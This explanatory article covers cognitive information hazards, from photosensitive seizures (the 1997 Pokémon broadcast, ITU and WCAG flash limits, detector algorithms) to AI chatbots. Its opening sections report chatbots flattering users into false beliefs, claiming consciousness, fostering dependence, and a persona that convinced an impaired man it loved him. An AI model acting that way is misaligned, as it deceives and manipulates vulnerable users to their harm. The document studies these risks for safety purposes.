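# Cognitive Information Hazards and AI-Generated Content

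## What a cognitive information hazard is

A cognitive information hazard is content that can injure or destabilise a person through the act of perceiving or understanding it. The clearest example is a flashing image that triggers an epileptic seizure. Other candidates are news reports of a suicide that lead vulnerable readers to imitate it, pictures that researchers alter by computer to shift what a viewer sees, and long conversations in which a chatbot strengthens a user's false beliefs. The evidence for these cases is very uneven, and some of the effects may be weaker than their reputation suggests. Generative AI has made the subject more urgent because it can produce images and text in large quantities and tailor them to one person.

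### Bostrom's information hazards

The usual starting point is the older, broader idea of an information hazard. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined it as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He catalogued such risks but left open how common they are and how they weigh against the benefits of knowledge.

Bostrom sorts hazards twice, and lays one scheme over the other. One scheme goes by the way the information travels:

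- data, such as the genome of a lethal pathogen
- an idea, such as the bare thought that fission could power a bomb
- attention, when someone points out a danger that was already public
- a template, when people absorb the habits of those around them
- signalling, when an act reveals something about the person who performs it
- evocation, when a vivid telling sets off mental processes that dry prose would leave dormant

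The other scheme classifies hazards by their effect. Information may strengthen an adversary, damage norms and markets, contribute to irrationality and error, spoil valuable states of mind, disrupt computer systems, or speed up dangerous technology. A weapon blueprint, for example, is a data hazard by mode and, in enemy hands, an adversarial hazard by effect.

Much of the catalogue concerns people who learn something that gives them power over others. Four categories matter more here because they cover information that harms the person who takes it in.

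A *neuropsychological hazard* comes from the particular way human brains are built, and would not arise in a more idealised mind. Bostrom's real-world example is photosensitive epilepsy, in which flashing light or certain patterns trigger seizures. He cites a 1997 Japanese cartoon broadcast that sent hundreds of children to hospital. A *psychological reaction hazard* harms people through their emotional response to information. Bostrom imagines a mother on her deathbed whose only son has died in a distant war. She will spend her last days in despair if the letter telling her arrives quickly, but die in peace if it is late. The letter is accurate, and it may even be better for her, all things considered, to know, so the hazard is only the distress the news causes her.

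*Distraction and temptation hazards* draw people's attention where they don't want it to go. The harm can be small, as when an advertising jingle gets stuck in someone's head, but a lush description of a fine Bordeaux may seriously harm a recovering alcoholic. Bostrom adds that future "hyper-stimuli", such as immersive virtual worlds, might be enormously addictive. A *role model hazard* corrupts people by setting a bad example. Bostrom cites the Werther effect, in which a publicised suicide can lead to more suicides.

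### Why truth is the wrong test

Bostrom deliberately excludes false information because many of the ways it harms people are obvious. That is reasonable for his project, but truth is the wrong test for this subject. A strobing image, which Bostrom includes, makes no statement and so is neither true nor false. A chatbot can also harm a user by falsely telling him he has made a historic discovery.

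Bostrom uses one way of saving the restriction to true information in another example. A believer reads in his scripture that he must drink sea water, and drinks it. The command is presumably mistaken, but the scripture does contain it, so Bostrom counts the harm as coming from true information. Similarly, one could say the user learned the true fact that the chatbot praised him. But then every lie becomes true information about what somebody said, and the restriction excludes nothing. This reasoning also fails to explain the strobe's harm, because a person with photosensitive epilepsy can safely learn from a friend in the next room that the screen is flashing.

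The term's meaning has also drifted. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026), a survey of what AI safety work covers and neglects, uses "information hazards" for misinformation and factual error, which is close to the opposite of what Bostrom meant.

### The working definition and three routes

The working definition of a cognitive information hazard is therefore any content, whether true, false or meaningless, that can harm the person who perceives or understands it. The harm can happen in three ways.

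Harm by the **sensory route** comes from physical features of the stimulus, such as brightness, contrast and flash rate, as with the seizure-triggering image. A description of the image is harmless, and a viewer who doesn't understand the story on screen is in as much danger as one who does.

In the **meaning route**, what the content says causes the harm. The letter to the dying mother would hurt her just as much in another handwriting or read aloud. Wording also matters, as Bostrom's evocation hazard implies, but a fair paraphrase does most of the same harm.

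In the **interaction route**, the hazard develops over a long exchange that adapts to the person. *You're Not Crazy*, a published case report, describes a woman with a new psychosis (a loss of contact with reality), linked to AI in the report's title. Her delusional thinking cleared fully on medication. In such cases, there may be no single message that a reader could identify as harmful. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* that one affectionate or flattering reply may be benign, but the same behaviour may not be if it is repeated and escalates.

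The routes can overlap, as when a film of a distressing event also flickers, but they are worth separating because they need different tests. An engineer can measure flashes in a video file without knowing who will watch it, while judging a three-week conversation requires reading more than one line of it.

### Hazard, harm, risk and susceptibility

It is more useful to distinguish hazard, harm and risk, although Bostrom's definition calls the hazard itself a risk. The *hazard* is the content that can injure someone. The *harm* is an injury that happens. The *risk* is how likely and how severe that injury is, given who sees the content and how often. The same hazard can therefore pose different risks. If an image would harm one viewer in ten thousand, showing it to a class of thirty will almost certainly hurt nobody, but broadcasting it to ten million people will hurt about a thousand.

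Akpinar and colleagues at Microsoft build their method on this distinction. They argue that a company cannot observe psychological harm directly in its chat records, because the harm depends on the user's circumstances and may emerge only over many exchanges. The company can observe the chatbot's side of the conversation, so they define eight chatbot behaviours that could plausibly lead to harm, including claiming to be conscious, promising to agree with the user whatever the evidence, and presenting the chatbot as a substitute for human relationships. A single instance in an ordinary chat means little. A conversation with a cluster of instances may deserve attention, but the cluster is not proof that the user was harmed.

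The risk also depends on the person's *susceptibility*, a trait or condition that makes them react to content that leaves most people unharmed. Susceptibility may be lasting, like photosensitivity, limited to a period of life, like recovery from alcoholism, or brief. Bostrom advises anyone who expects to become more susceptible to dangerous illusions for a time to arrange restraints beforehand, as Odysseus did when he had himself tied to the mast before hearing the Sirens.

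People do not always know that they are susceptible. Psychiatrists told TIME that most people can use chatbots without trouble and that a small group may be especially vulnerable to delusional thinking after extended use. Some press accounts describe users with no earlier diagnosis, though clinicians caution that these users may still have had a hidden risk factor. That caution is sensible, but if every harmed user is assumed to have had a latent weakness, susceptibility cannot be used to predict who will be harmed, even though it can explain any case afterward. The concept is useful when someone can identify the trait independently of the injury, as doctors can with photosensitivity, and it is much vaguer otherwise.

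### Where the concept stops

**Dangerous instructions.** A bomb blueprint harms other people, not its reader. *KSAFE-MM* (2026), a benchmark for testing AI models on risks in Korean culture, draws a similar line between harms that come directly from exposure to content and secondary harms that depend on how people use it. When a suicidal reader sees a text that describes a method of suicide, the reader is also the victim, so the text has to be classified by how it causes harm. It is an instruction to the extent that it supplies a means, because the injury comes from a later act. If its tone or an example to imitate also moves the reader towards that act, it is to that extent a cognitive information hazard of the meaning route. A page that does both gives an editor two separate problems to fix. *KSAFE-MM* places all self-harm content in the class that harms by exposure, which is simpler to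 administer but hides this distinction.

In Bostrom's example of ordinary misinformation, false information leads people to think a carcinogenic medicine is safe, and the medicine injures them. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) lists a comparable case. A 76-year-old retiree with cognitive impairment believed that "Big sis Billie", a persona of a Meta chatbot, was a real woman who loved him. He set out to meet her, fell, and later died as a result.

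Like the medicine example, this case appears to involve a false belief, an action that was reasonable given that belief, and a physical injury. But the belief took hold differently. Anyone who trusted the label would swallow the pill, and an accurate label would correct the belief, whereas most people would not travel to meet a chatbot. The study points to a simulated intimate relationship that nothing corrected, and to the man's loneliness and cognitive vulnerability. These factors place the case on the interaction route, but less securely than a seizure belongs on the sensory route, because it is a single incident and no one can say what he would have believed without the chatbot.

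**Persuasion.** Changing someone's mind, even by unfair means, does not in itself injure them. The machine-learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) provides the test case in a talk, *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*. He fears that AI will produce video, audio and text aimed at his brain, and that he "wouldn't stand a chance" against it. His evidence concerns adversarial perturbations, small changes to an image computed to make a neural network misclassify it. People looked at two pictures, neither of a cat, and chose the more cat-like one. A subtle perturbation that pushed computer models towards "cat" also biased the human choices by 2 to 3%.

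The altered picture influences viewers through their senses, and most would struggle to say what had influenced them. But nobody in the experiment was harmed, so the picture is not a hazard under the working definition. The experiment is evidence that a mechanism exists, though the effect is small compared with what people fear. Influence becomes hazardous when its result is itself damage, such as a compulsion, a seizure or a delusion. The same text can be hazardous to some readers and not others, as with Bostrom's description of wine, which merely tempts most readers but endangers an alcoholic.

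**Loss of skill.** Chalkidis and Søgaard group deskilling and addiction together as results of over-reliance on AI. They found almost no technical research on either. Of about 18,000 papers at leading AI conferences in 2025, ten dealt with threats to cognitive and mental health, and none dealt with deskilling. A student who lets an assistant write every essay may lose the ability to write one. This harm is real, but it is not a cognitive information hazard, because it comes from the missed practice and not from the content of the essays. Addiction is harder to classify. A user may return out of habit, or because the chatbot keeps saying that it needs them. The second case belongs to the interaction route, and Akpinar and colleagues include it among their eight behaviours as "attachment reinforcement".

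### The image that stops the brain

Popular ideas about such hazards draw heavily on fiction. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Basilisks* traces the theme from Medusa and the basilisk, whose glance kills, through stories of alien broadcasts that madden their listeners. The computer-age version owes much to David Langford's short story "BLIT", published in the magazine *Interzone* in 1988. In *What if ... the human brain could be hacked into?* Langford recalls reading about the failures of pattern-recognition software and reading Douglas Hofstadter's account of Gödel's theorem, which presents the proof as a kind of Trojan horse that crashes mathematics from within. He combined the two ideas and imagined a picture that the brain cannot process and that shuts it down. In Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash* (1992), a virus crashes the brain through the visual cortex.

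The word "cognitohazard" comes from the SCP Foundation, a collaborative fiction project about a secret organization that keeps supernatural objects contained. SCP Wiki's *Glossary of Terms* reserves the word for things that are dangerous to perceive, and uses "infohazard" for things that take effect when someone describes or mentions them. This distinction is similar to the one between the sensory and meaning routes. Forum writers later blurred it by using "cognitohazard" for any information that harms the person who knows it. The basilisk also gave its name to Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI. One web forum banned the thought experiment for years.

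The idea was easily extended to AI. Researchers altered a photograph of a cat so that both people and software tended to see a dog, and MIT Technology Review covered the work under the headline *Human brains and AIs can be hacked with these weird tweaked photos* (2018). Forum writers went further, telling stories about AI-made patterns that take control of anyone who looks at them and arguing about whether such patterns could exist. Sceptics doubt that one image would work on different people, or even on the same person from another angle. Others answer that the brain did not evolve to resist an adversary able to search so thoroughly for its weak points.

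Langford hopes that the lethal image is impossible. He also invented weaker images for the story that only cause convulsions, and real images can do the same to people with photosensitive epilepsy.

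## The 1997 Pokémon broadcast and how images trigger seizures

On the evening of 16 December 1997, TV Tokyo and its partner stations showed the 38th episode of the cartoon *Pokémon*. About twenty minutes in, the character Pikachu strikes a missile with an electric attack, and the background flickers between red and blue at about 12 hertz (12 cycles a second). The scene that doctors later blamed lasted about four seconds. Emergency calls from all over Japan began immediately afterwards.

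*Pokémon Story* (Hatakeyama and Kubo, 2000), co-written by one of the show's producers, Kubo, draws on TV Tokyo's own inquiry. Rapid flicker, nicknamed "paka-paka", was a common technique in Japanese animation. The network counted 25 passages of flicker, strobing or very quick cuts lasting a second or more in this episode, compared with an average of 7.6 per episode in the first 37. This was also the first episode to flicker the entire background between red and blue.

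A smaller incident had occurred in March of that year, when four children fell ill while watching a cartoon on the public broadcaster NHK. One of them had to stay in hospital. NHK did not investigate the cause, and it did not disclose the case until the day after the Pokémon broadcast.

### How many people it hurt

*Photic- and pattern-induced seizures* (Fisher, Harding and colleagues, 2005) gives the usual figure of 685 children taken to hospital. TV Tokyo eventually learned of about 750, of whom 135 stayed overnight. Not all of them had seizures. The health ministry's list of symptoms also includes headaches, nausea and general malaise, and HealthDay (2004) reports only that "more than 100" people had seizures.

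Sheets reports in *How Pokémon sent hundreds of Japanese children to hospital in 1997* that about 4.6 million households tuned in. The 685 hospital cases therefore amount to about 1.5 per 10,000 households. But a household may have had several children watching, or none. TV Tokyo's researchers estimated that 3.45 million children aged 4 to 12 were watching, which gives about 2 cases per 10,000 children. The rate for all young viewers must be somewhat lower, because teenagers watched too.

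Both rates leave out seizures that parents did not recognise or dealt with at home, and both count a child with nausea the same as a child with convulsions. They are also averages across an audience in which most people had almost no risk of a seizure and a few had a high risk.

The hospital count leaves out the milder complaints. *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy* (Jordan and Vanderheiden, 2024) cites an official report that found more than 10% of viewers had symptoms such as headache and dizziness. If that rate held for the 3.45 million children, over 300,000 of them would have had symptoms, about 500 times the number who went to hospital.

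### From flicker to seizure

Seizures triggered by images start in the visual cortex, the region at the back of the brain that processes signals from the eyes. According to *Visually sensitive seizures*, a review for the Epilepsy Foundation (Fisher, Acharya and colleagues, 2022), an image can trigger a seizure only if it provokes a large response and makes the nerve cells fire together. Stripes that drift across a screen can be uncomfortable and provoke strong brain activity, but they do not provoke seizures, presumably because they fail to synchronise the cells.

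Most brains can contain this activity. In photosensitive people the visual cortex is over-excitable, and the mechanisms that normally stop large groups of cells from firing together may be impaired. Abnormal discharges begin once the synchronised activity covers more than a critical area of cortex, the size of which differs from person to person. The discharges can then spread forward to the parietal and frontal lobes. In one imaging study, the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, was involved only when a whole-body convulsion followed.

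Doctors can observe the early stages of this process without causing a convulsion. They flash a lamp at various rates while an electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Abnormal discharges triggered by the flashes are called a photoparoxysmal response and can occur with or without a seizure.

The response is not clearly distinct from a seizure. *The human photosensitive epilepsy model for clinical proof-of-principle trials* (Kasteleijn-Nolst Trenité and Löscher, 2025) describes an experiment on children whose discharges came with no outward sign. All of them were slower at a simple movement task during the discharges, and the experimenters concluded that the discharges were seizures. Sensitivity also varies. In a 1953 study of 27 children with epilepsy, light of everyday intensity could trigger attacks in 5 children, and only intense laboratory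 flicker could trigger them in another 15. The other 7 had only discharges.

The physical features that make an image dangerous all make the response larger, more synchronized, or both. Flash frequency matters because a regular flash makes the cells fire in time with it. The 2005 review by Fisher and colleagues gives 15 to 25 hertz as the most provocative range, although some patients react to much slower or faster flashes. Contrast matters because cells respond more strongly to a larger difference between light and dark. In one experiment, reducing the contrast of the flicker greatly reduced photoparoxysmal responses while leaving the content of the pictures largely intact.

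A larger image is more likely to trigger a seizure because it stimulates more of the cortex. This explains a 1979 finding, described in *Photo-Dependent Reflex Seizures* (Strzelecka, Mazurkiewicz and colleagues, 2022), that the share of photosensitive patients affected by television rose steeply as they sat closer to the screen. Covering one eye offers some protection, but closing both generally does not, because bright light passes through the eyelids.

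Red has an effect separate from brightness, and the Pokémon scene is hard to explain without it because the red and blue fields differed relatively little in brightness. Salon (1999) reported that Japanese researchers had traced the seizures to the rapid change of colour. The 2022 review by Fisher and colleagues describes two mechanisms, one that reacts to deep red light and one that reacts to the amount of light whatever its colour. In tests, filters aimed at only one mechanism failed to suppress the photoparoxysmal response in about half of cases, while filters aimed at both suppressed it in 90%. Sensitivity to colour also tends to appear at lower flash rates than sensitivity to white light, so a trigger at 12 hertz is not surprising.

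Some images can trigger seizures without flashing. The first published case of pattern sensitivity, also from 1953, was a boy who had seizures when he gazed at striped curtains or his father's tie. Window blinds, escalators and ceiling tiles can also trigger seizures in some patients. The risk is highest when the stripes are regular, and it rises with their contrast, their brightness and the area they cover.

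This account explains when a seizure can occur better than how it occurs. Kasteleijn-Nolst Trenité and Löscher still call the mechanisms of photosensitivity "largely unknown". Researchers have linked several genes to the trait but cannot yet explain how the genetic differences lead to a seizure.

### Who is susceptible

Visual stimuli can provoke seizures in up to 1 person in 4,000, according to the 2022 review. The 2005 review gave about 1 in 10,000 for the whole population and 1 in 4,000 for people aged 5 to 24. The photoparoxysmal response is far more common, with estimates ranging from 0.3% to 8% of the general population. One study found it in 8.3% of 743 healthy children. It is most common between the ages of 10 and 20, and more common in girls and women. It is also highly heritable, and if one identical twin has it, the other almost always does.

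These figures imply that for every person who has had a seizure from a visual trigger, between 12 and 320 people would show abnormal discharges under a flashing lamp. The range is wide partly because the studies sampled very different groups. Most people who would show these discharges will never find out, because only a few groups of healthy people, such as air force applicants, are routinely tested.

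Doctors can in principle identify photosensitivity before it causes any injury, but the injury often comes first. Only 24% of the people who had a seizure during the Pokémon episode had ever had one before. The others and their parents would have had no reason to think that a warning addressed to people with epilepsy applied to them.

### Did the broadcast cause epilepsy?

The broadcast certainly caused seizures. A Japanese team that included the paediatrician Okumura followed the patients for several years to try to find out whether it also caused epilepsy, a lasting tendency to have seizures. HealthDay reported that the team sent questionnaires to the doctors of 103 people who had seizures during the episode and received detailed information on 91.

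Of the 91 patients, 24 already had a diagnosis of epilepsy, and half of these had at least one more seizure. The other 67 had no history of seizures, and 13 of them (19%) had another during the follow-up, on average about three years later. Ten of the children with repeated seizures received a diagnosis of juvenile myoclonic epilepsy or another generalised epilepsy.

For most of the 67, the broadcast therefore revealed a susceptibility that rarely showed itself in ordinary life. Okumura attributed this to the rarity of such extremely provocative scenes. The 13 are harder to interpret, but the researchers thought that those who later developed epilepsy would probably have done so without the cartoon. The long delay and the strong inheritance of photosensitivity support this view. The 2005 review likewise found no evidence that flashing light raises the chance of later epilepsy in predisposed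 people.

But the follow-up, as reported, had no comparison group. To rule out a small causal effect, researchers would need to know how many equally photosensitive children who missed the episode later developed epilepsy, and nobody had identified those children. The evidence favours the view that the seizures revealed an existing susceptibility rather than caused epilepsy, but it does not exclude the possibility that they made the condition worse in a few children.

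More recent, much smaller cases fit the same pattern. *Red-light flashing pens and seizures in children* describes two patients in whom a novelty pen with a flashing red light provoked seizures and revealed previously unrecognised epilepsy. Both did well with medication and changes to their surroundings.

### Discomfort without epilepsy

Flashing images can make people ill without causing a seizure. Epilepsy Scotland's *Photosensitive epilepsy* (2021) states that feeling unwell after a visual trigger is not photosensitive epilepsy, and that people with migraine, for example, can react this way. The question is whether these reactions are related to the process that causes the seizures.

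*A Cerebral Basis for Visual Discomfort and Visual Stress* (Hibbard, Allen and colleagues, 2026) argues that discomfort and seizure risk depend on the same features of an image, although only a small minority of viewers are in danger of a seizure. The review finds that the stripes and flicker that trigger seizures in some people bring on migraine in others, and cause discomfort or illusions of colour, shape and motion in many more. Strong colour differences and deep red light, both involved in the Pokémon scene, also make images more uncomfortable to look at.

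Their explanation starts with natural scenes, where contrast is high across large areas and falls steadily towards fine detail, in a proportion that hardly varies between scenes. The visual system has adapted to this regularity and can represent such a scene with relatively few active cells. A striped blind concentrates its contrast at a single scale, often close to the one human vision is most sensitive to. The brain processes it inefficiently, responding strongly and using a lot of energy. When people rate photographs, paintings and random textures for discomfort, each image's distance from the natural proportion predicts nearly half of the variation in their ratings.

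An experiment with flickering stripes only partly fit the theory, which suggests that the patterns people detect most easily at low contrast should be the most unpleasant at high contrast. Discomfort depended much more on flicker rate than on stripe width, a difference that the detection data did not predict.

Meaning can also contribute. Some people feel disgust at clusters of holes, particularly on skin, where the holes suggest disease. Experimenters can scramble such a picture to remove the holes while keeping the same mix of coarse and fine contrast, and this disrupts the aversion. That part of the reaction follows the meaning route, unlike the discomfort caused by plain stripes, which follows the sensory one.

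### Mass psychogenic illness

In *Pokémon Contagion*, Radford and Bartholomew give the best-known alternative explanation for the thousands of milder cases in the Pokémon incident. They count more than 12,000 affected children and argue that photosensitive epilepsy explains only a tiny fraction of the cases. They attribute the rest to mass psychogenic illness, in which anxiety and suggestion spread real symptoms through a group without a physical cause. In their account, dramatic news reports about a small number of genuine seizures frightened other children into feeling ill.

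The first wave of hospital cases came too early for social contagion to explain it. The flicker filled the screens at about 6:51 pm, and by 7:30 the fire-defence agency had counted 618 children taken to hospital, according to Radford's (2012) *The Pokémon Panic of 1997*. NHK first reported the incident at 8 pm, and the children had been watching in separate homes across the country, so neither the news nor schoolyard talk could have reached them. Radford accepted this in an interview for Vice's *Did Pokemon actually give kids seizures in the 90s*, where he put the number of genuine cases at about 600 and said the contagion came two days later, when the whole school was discussing it.

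The timing of the later cases gives the theory some support. GGRecon's *Experts explain the infamous Pokemon episode that hospitalised thousands* quotes the paper's observation that the number of reported victims rose after children had heard alarming accounts from the media, friends and schools. Publicity can increase reports of symptoms. In *An Experimental Study of Effects of Media Implication on Self-Report Symptoms*, which involved 674 people, 10.6% of those who watched a video about mobile phone use reported headaches, compared with 5.4% of a control group. A similar effect in Japan could explain much of a 10% symptom rate.

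However, reports can rise without a rise in illness. The late reports concerned symptoms the children said they had felt during the broadcast. A child with a mild headache on Tuesday evening may not have mentioned it until a teacher asked on Thursday. Radford and Bartholomew also point out that the victims were nearly all schoolchildren in early adolescence. This is weak evidence for suggestion, because schoolchildren made up much of the audience and photosensitivity is most common at about that age.

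The paper's larger weakness is that its subtitle, "Photosensitive Epilepsy or Mass Psychogenic Illness?", offers only two explanations. Visual discomfort is a third possibility. It can cause brief headaches, dizziness and nausea in people without epilepsy, and many of the children described these symptoms. All three probably contributed, but nobody can now work out their proportions from the totals.

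Better data could have distinguished suggestion from a physical effect, since suggestion should affect children wherever they sat, while a physical effect should be stronger close to the screen. The health ministry's researchers also surveyed 9,209 pupils, of whom 4,026 had watched the episode. The other 5,183 could provide the base rate of headaches among children on an ordinary Tuesday evening.

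There is much less evidence that several stations replayed the flashing sequence that evening and caused a "second wave" of illness. Radford makes this claim, and Jordan and Vanderheiden repeat it. The fan site Dogasu's Backpack, in its *"Cyber Soldier Porygon" Rumor Guide*, traced it to a single sentence in a Reuters report, which CNN repeated, and the BBC made the same claim that day. None of these outlets named a station or programme, or gave a number of victims. TV Tokyo had refused requests for the footage, and the Japanese news programmes that the site could find showed the scene only as still pictures. The first bulletins of the evening do not survive online, so the claim is neither proven nor refuted.

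Science-Based Medicine's *How to approach psychogenic symptoms* gives a neurologist's way of combining the explanations. Doctors use the term "psychogenic overlay" when anxiety adds symptoms to a physical problem. If that happened in Japan, the flashing images and the alarming news about them were both hazards to children that week, and limits on flashing images can protect people only from the images.

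## Flash limits and the law on flashing images

Britain's Independent Television Commission (ITC), then the regulator of commercial television, first issued guidance limiting flashing images in November 1994, three years before the Pokémon broadcast. According to 4rfv's *ITC Revise Guidance on Strobing Images* (2001), when the ITC revised the guidance in 2001, it aimed to quantify the dangerous features of a picture wherever possible so that programme makers could check their material. Ofcom, the ITC's successor, took over the guidance. In 2005 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, adopted the limits as a recommendation for broadcasters worldwide.

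### The limits

ITU's current *Guidance for the reduction of photosensitive epileptic seizures caused by television* (2023) defines a flash as a pair of opposite changes in luminance, where the picture brightens and then darkens, or the reverse. Luminance is the amount of light a surface gives off, measured in candelas per square metre (cd/m²). On an ordinary television, where full white is taken as 200 cd/m², a flash is potentially harmful if the two states differ by at least 20 cd/m² and the darker one is below 160 cd/m². A change to or from saturated red is also potentially harmful, whatever its brightness.

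A sequence breaks the limit if it has more than three such flashes within any one second and the flashing areas together cover more than a quarter of the screen. Quick cuts between bright and dark shots count too if they make parts of the screen flash.

High-dynamic-range pictures can be much brighter, so above 160 cd/m² ITU uses relative contrast instead, which is the difference between the two luminances divided by their sum. This must not exceed 1/17. With that limit, the two tests agree at 160 cd/m², since (180 − 160) / (180 + 160) = 1/17.

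Striped patterns have their own limits. A pattern with more than five pairs of light and dark stripes may be harmful if it covers over 40% of the screen, or over 25% if the stripes flash, oscillate or change direction. Stripes that drift smoothly in one direction are exempt, which fits the finding that drifting stripes do not synchronise brain cells.

The equivalent rule for web pages is success criterion 2.3.1 of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), which W3C explains in *Understanding SC 2.3.1 Three Flashes or Below Threshold (Level A)*. The criterion also allows up to three flashes a second. A change in luminance counts if it is at least 10% of the maximum and the darker state is below 80% of the maximum. With white at 200 cd/m², those thresholds are again 20 and 160 cd/m².

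The web's area limit is much stricter than television's. W3C, the consortium that publishes the guidelines, sets it at a quarter of any 10-degree field of view, because people are most sensitive in central vision. On W3C's reference screen of 1024 by 768 pixels, that is about 21,800 pixels, or less than 3% of the screen. The television limit, a quarter of the screen, would allow nine times as much. Jordan and Vanderheiden estimate that at typical viewing distances the web limit leaves about 10% of photosensitive people at risk, compared with about 57% for the quarter-of-screen limit.

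The ITU's document is only a recommendation. In Britain, rule 2.12 of the Broadcasting Code, in Ofcom's *Section two harm offence*, requires television broadcasters to keep the risk to photosensitive viewers low. They may broadcast a warning instead if following the guidance is not reasonably practicable and the flashing is editorially justified. The warning is a weak substitute because it does little for viewers who do not know they are photosensitive. Clearcast, which approves British television advertisements, does not give advertisers this option. According to its *NOG 4. Harm and Offence*, it tests every submission with a flash analyser and rejects those that fail.

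### How a checker applies them

The best-known analysers are the Harding Flash and Pattern Analyzer and the Photosensitive Epilepsy Analysis Tool (PEAT), whose developers describe both in TRACE RERC's *Publication of TRACE Research on Photosensitive Epilepsy Guidelines* (2024). Kothari and Srivastava (2021), in *Flikcer*, published the steps of a simpler checker that they wrote as school students in Delhi:

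1. Convert the value of every pixel into luminance.
2. Subtract the previous frame, pixel by pixel.
3. Rank the pixels that brightened, and average the largest changes over a quarter of the picture. Do the same for the pixels that darkened, and keep the larger average.
4. Add up these averages from frame to frame for as long as the picture keeps changing in the same direction. When the direction reverses, store the total.
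5. Mark every total of 20 cd/m² or more, and count how many fall within a second.

Suppose a harmless five-second clip, at 50 frames a second, shows a dim room. A grey wall fills 40% of the picture. Someone switches a lamp on at one second, off at two, on at three and off at four. A charger light covering 0.5% of the picture blinks slowly in a corner.

In the dark, the wall has a signal level of 400, or 20.06 cd/m² in ITU's conversion table. The lamp takes two frames to reach full brightness, and the wall's luminance rises to 37.48 and then to 61.52 cd/m². The first step is 17.42 cd/m², too small to count alone. The second is 24.04, and the checker adds the two because both are increases, for a total rise of 41.46 cd/m². The wall fills more than a quarter of the picture, so the averaging in step 3 doesn't dilute the change. Almost a second later the lamp goes off, and the checker records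 a fall of 41.46 cd/m².

The rise and fall in luminance count as one potentially harmful flash because the difference is over 20 cd/m² and the darker state is well under 160 cd/m². The clip exceeds the area limit but still passes because it has only two such flashes, never more than one within a second. The charger light passes because its area is small. Even if its luminance changes by 100 cd/m², the average change over a quarter of the picture is only 2 cd/m². The web rule gives the same results, with the wall going from 10% to 31% of maximum luminance and the charger light covering about 3,900 pixels.

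Real checkers can disagree about less clear-cut clips. The code that Kothari and Srivastava published counts single changes instead of pairs, so it flags a fourth change within a second, although ITU permits six. It is also too lenient on saturated red, which it doesn't test for. Jordan and Vanderheiden found that none of the five major guidelines specifies how quickly a change must happen to count as part of a flash, and they propose 66 milliseconds. Venera Technologies' *Automated File QC System Update For Photosensitive Epilepsy (PSE)* (2019) reports that a complaint to Ofcom had exposed inconsistent readings of the British rules, and that broadcasters had to test against a revised ITU text from January 2019.

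### What the limits achieve

Seizures attributed to television fell in Japan after the guidelines came in, according to *Red-light flashing pens and seizures in children*. This is encouraging, but the fall alone doesn't show how much the guidelines contributed, because other things changed too. Flat screens, for instance, eventually replaced the older sets, which flickered constantly.

ITU expects its limits to protect the overwhelming majority of photosensitive people, which seems to conflict with the estimate that 57% remain at risk. This may be because the estimate appears to cover anything the area limit would permit, while the number of seizures depends on what broadcasters show. ITU notes that harmful flashes are rare in natural-looking scenes. It also warns that more than five seconds of continuous flashing might be risky even within the limits.

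The television limits also rest on an outdated assumption that white on a screen is 200 cd/m². Some phones now exceed 1,000, so the same video produces a much larger change in light on those phones than the checker calculated. Virtual-reality headsets fill so much of the visual field that a quarter of their screen far exceeds the web limit, and Jordan and Vanderheiden recommend the stricter web measure for them.

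The ITU concedes that no single organisation controls every step from filming to viewing. For the most sensitive viewers, it suggests a filter in the television set that reduces flicker between 10 and 30 hertz, though this blurs the picture somewhat. Apple took a similar approach in 2023, adding a setting to its devices that dims flashing lights in supported videos.

### Uploads and consumer products

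Broadcasters can check a programme before transmission, but no one does the same for most online video. *FlashGuard* (Pendyala, 2025) notes that most video platforms do not enforce the WCAG limits, which leaves viewers to protect themselves. Freeman (2025), in *Toward Accessible and Safe Live Streaming Using Distributed Content Filtering with MoQ*, knew of no social media platform that automatically makes safer versions of flashing videos. Since 2020, TikTok has offered an option that stops risky videos from playing, though it apparently does not cover live streams.

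Live video is harder to screen because nobody can inspect it in advance. Freeman built a system that holds back each one-second piece of a stream until another computer has checked it for strobing. Viewers who turned on the filter saw the stream about a second later than everyone else. His strobe detector was a deliberately simple demonstration, so the result is better evidence of the delay than of how well such a filter would protect people.

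Pendyala, a high-school student, tested a filter that works on the viewer's own screen. It compares colours from frame to frame, then darkens or smooths the areas that flash. In a test on artificial videos, it caught 86 of 100 risky ones and wrongly flagged 26 of 100 safe ones. The "risky" and "safe" labels came from PEAT, another program, so these figures measure agreement with PEAT, not protection from seizures.

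If only one upload in a thousand were risky, a detector with these error rates would flag about 300 safe videos for every risky one it caught. With that many false alarms, a platform could hardly delete every flagged video, but a photosensitive viewer might still accept them, because a false alarm only makes the picture duller for a while.

Other tools leave the decision to people. Guidance from Amarillo College describes course software that warns teachers when an animated image they upload could induce seizures, and recommends removing the image unless the course needs it. Dawkins's *Can artificial intelligence stop the harsh reality of internet trolling?* describes unFlash, a browser plug-in that learns from flashing images that users report on Twitter. Its weakness is that someone has to see the image first.

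Interactive graphics are another problem because what appears on screen can depend on what the user does. *Photosensitive Accessibility for Interactive Data Visualizations* tested 1,132 interactive and animated graphics and found existing checking methods unreliable for some of them.

The television and web limits don't cover toys. The novelty pen that provoked seizures in two girls flashed about 15 times a second, five times the television rate limit. It came with a warning, but *Red-light flashing pens and seizures in children* describes such warnings as vague and easy to overlook. The paper calls for international rules on flashing lights in products available to children.

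### AI-generated video

Safety tests for AI video generators largely ignore flashing. *T2VSafetyBench* (Miao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) lists 12 categories of risk, drawn from AI companies' usage policies and a survey of safety practitioners. They include pornography, gore, discrimination and copyright infringement, but none covers flashes or striped patterns.

The "temporal risk" category covers videos whose frames look innocent one by one but are inappropriate in sequence, such as a billboard that displays an obscenity in two halves. The risk there comes from the video's meaning rather than from flashing. The test could not have measured flashing because the AI model that judged the videos was given only one frame per second. Three flashes in one second involve six changes of brightness, nearly all of which would fall between those frames.

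The newer tests have the same gap. In *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied generators that show a video while still making it, so checking the finished file is too late. They count 14 categories in T2VSafetyBench, apparently by treating its three kinds of temporal risk separately, and test four categories of their own. Some of their moderators examined all 16 frames of each second, which is enough to detect slow flicker. But the detectors looked for content such as nudity and harmful sequences of actions, and none measured changes in luminance.

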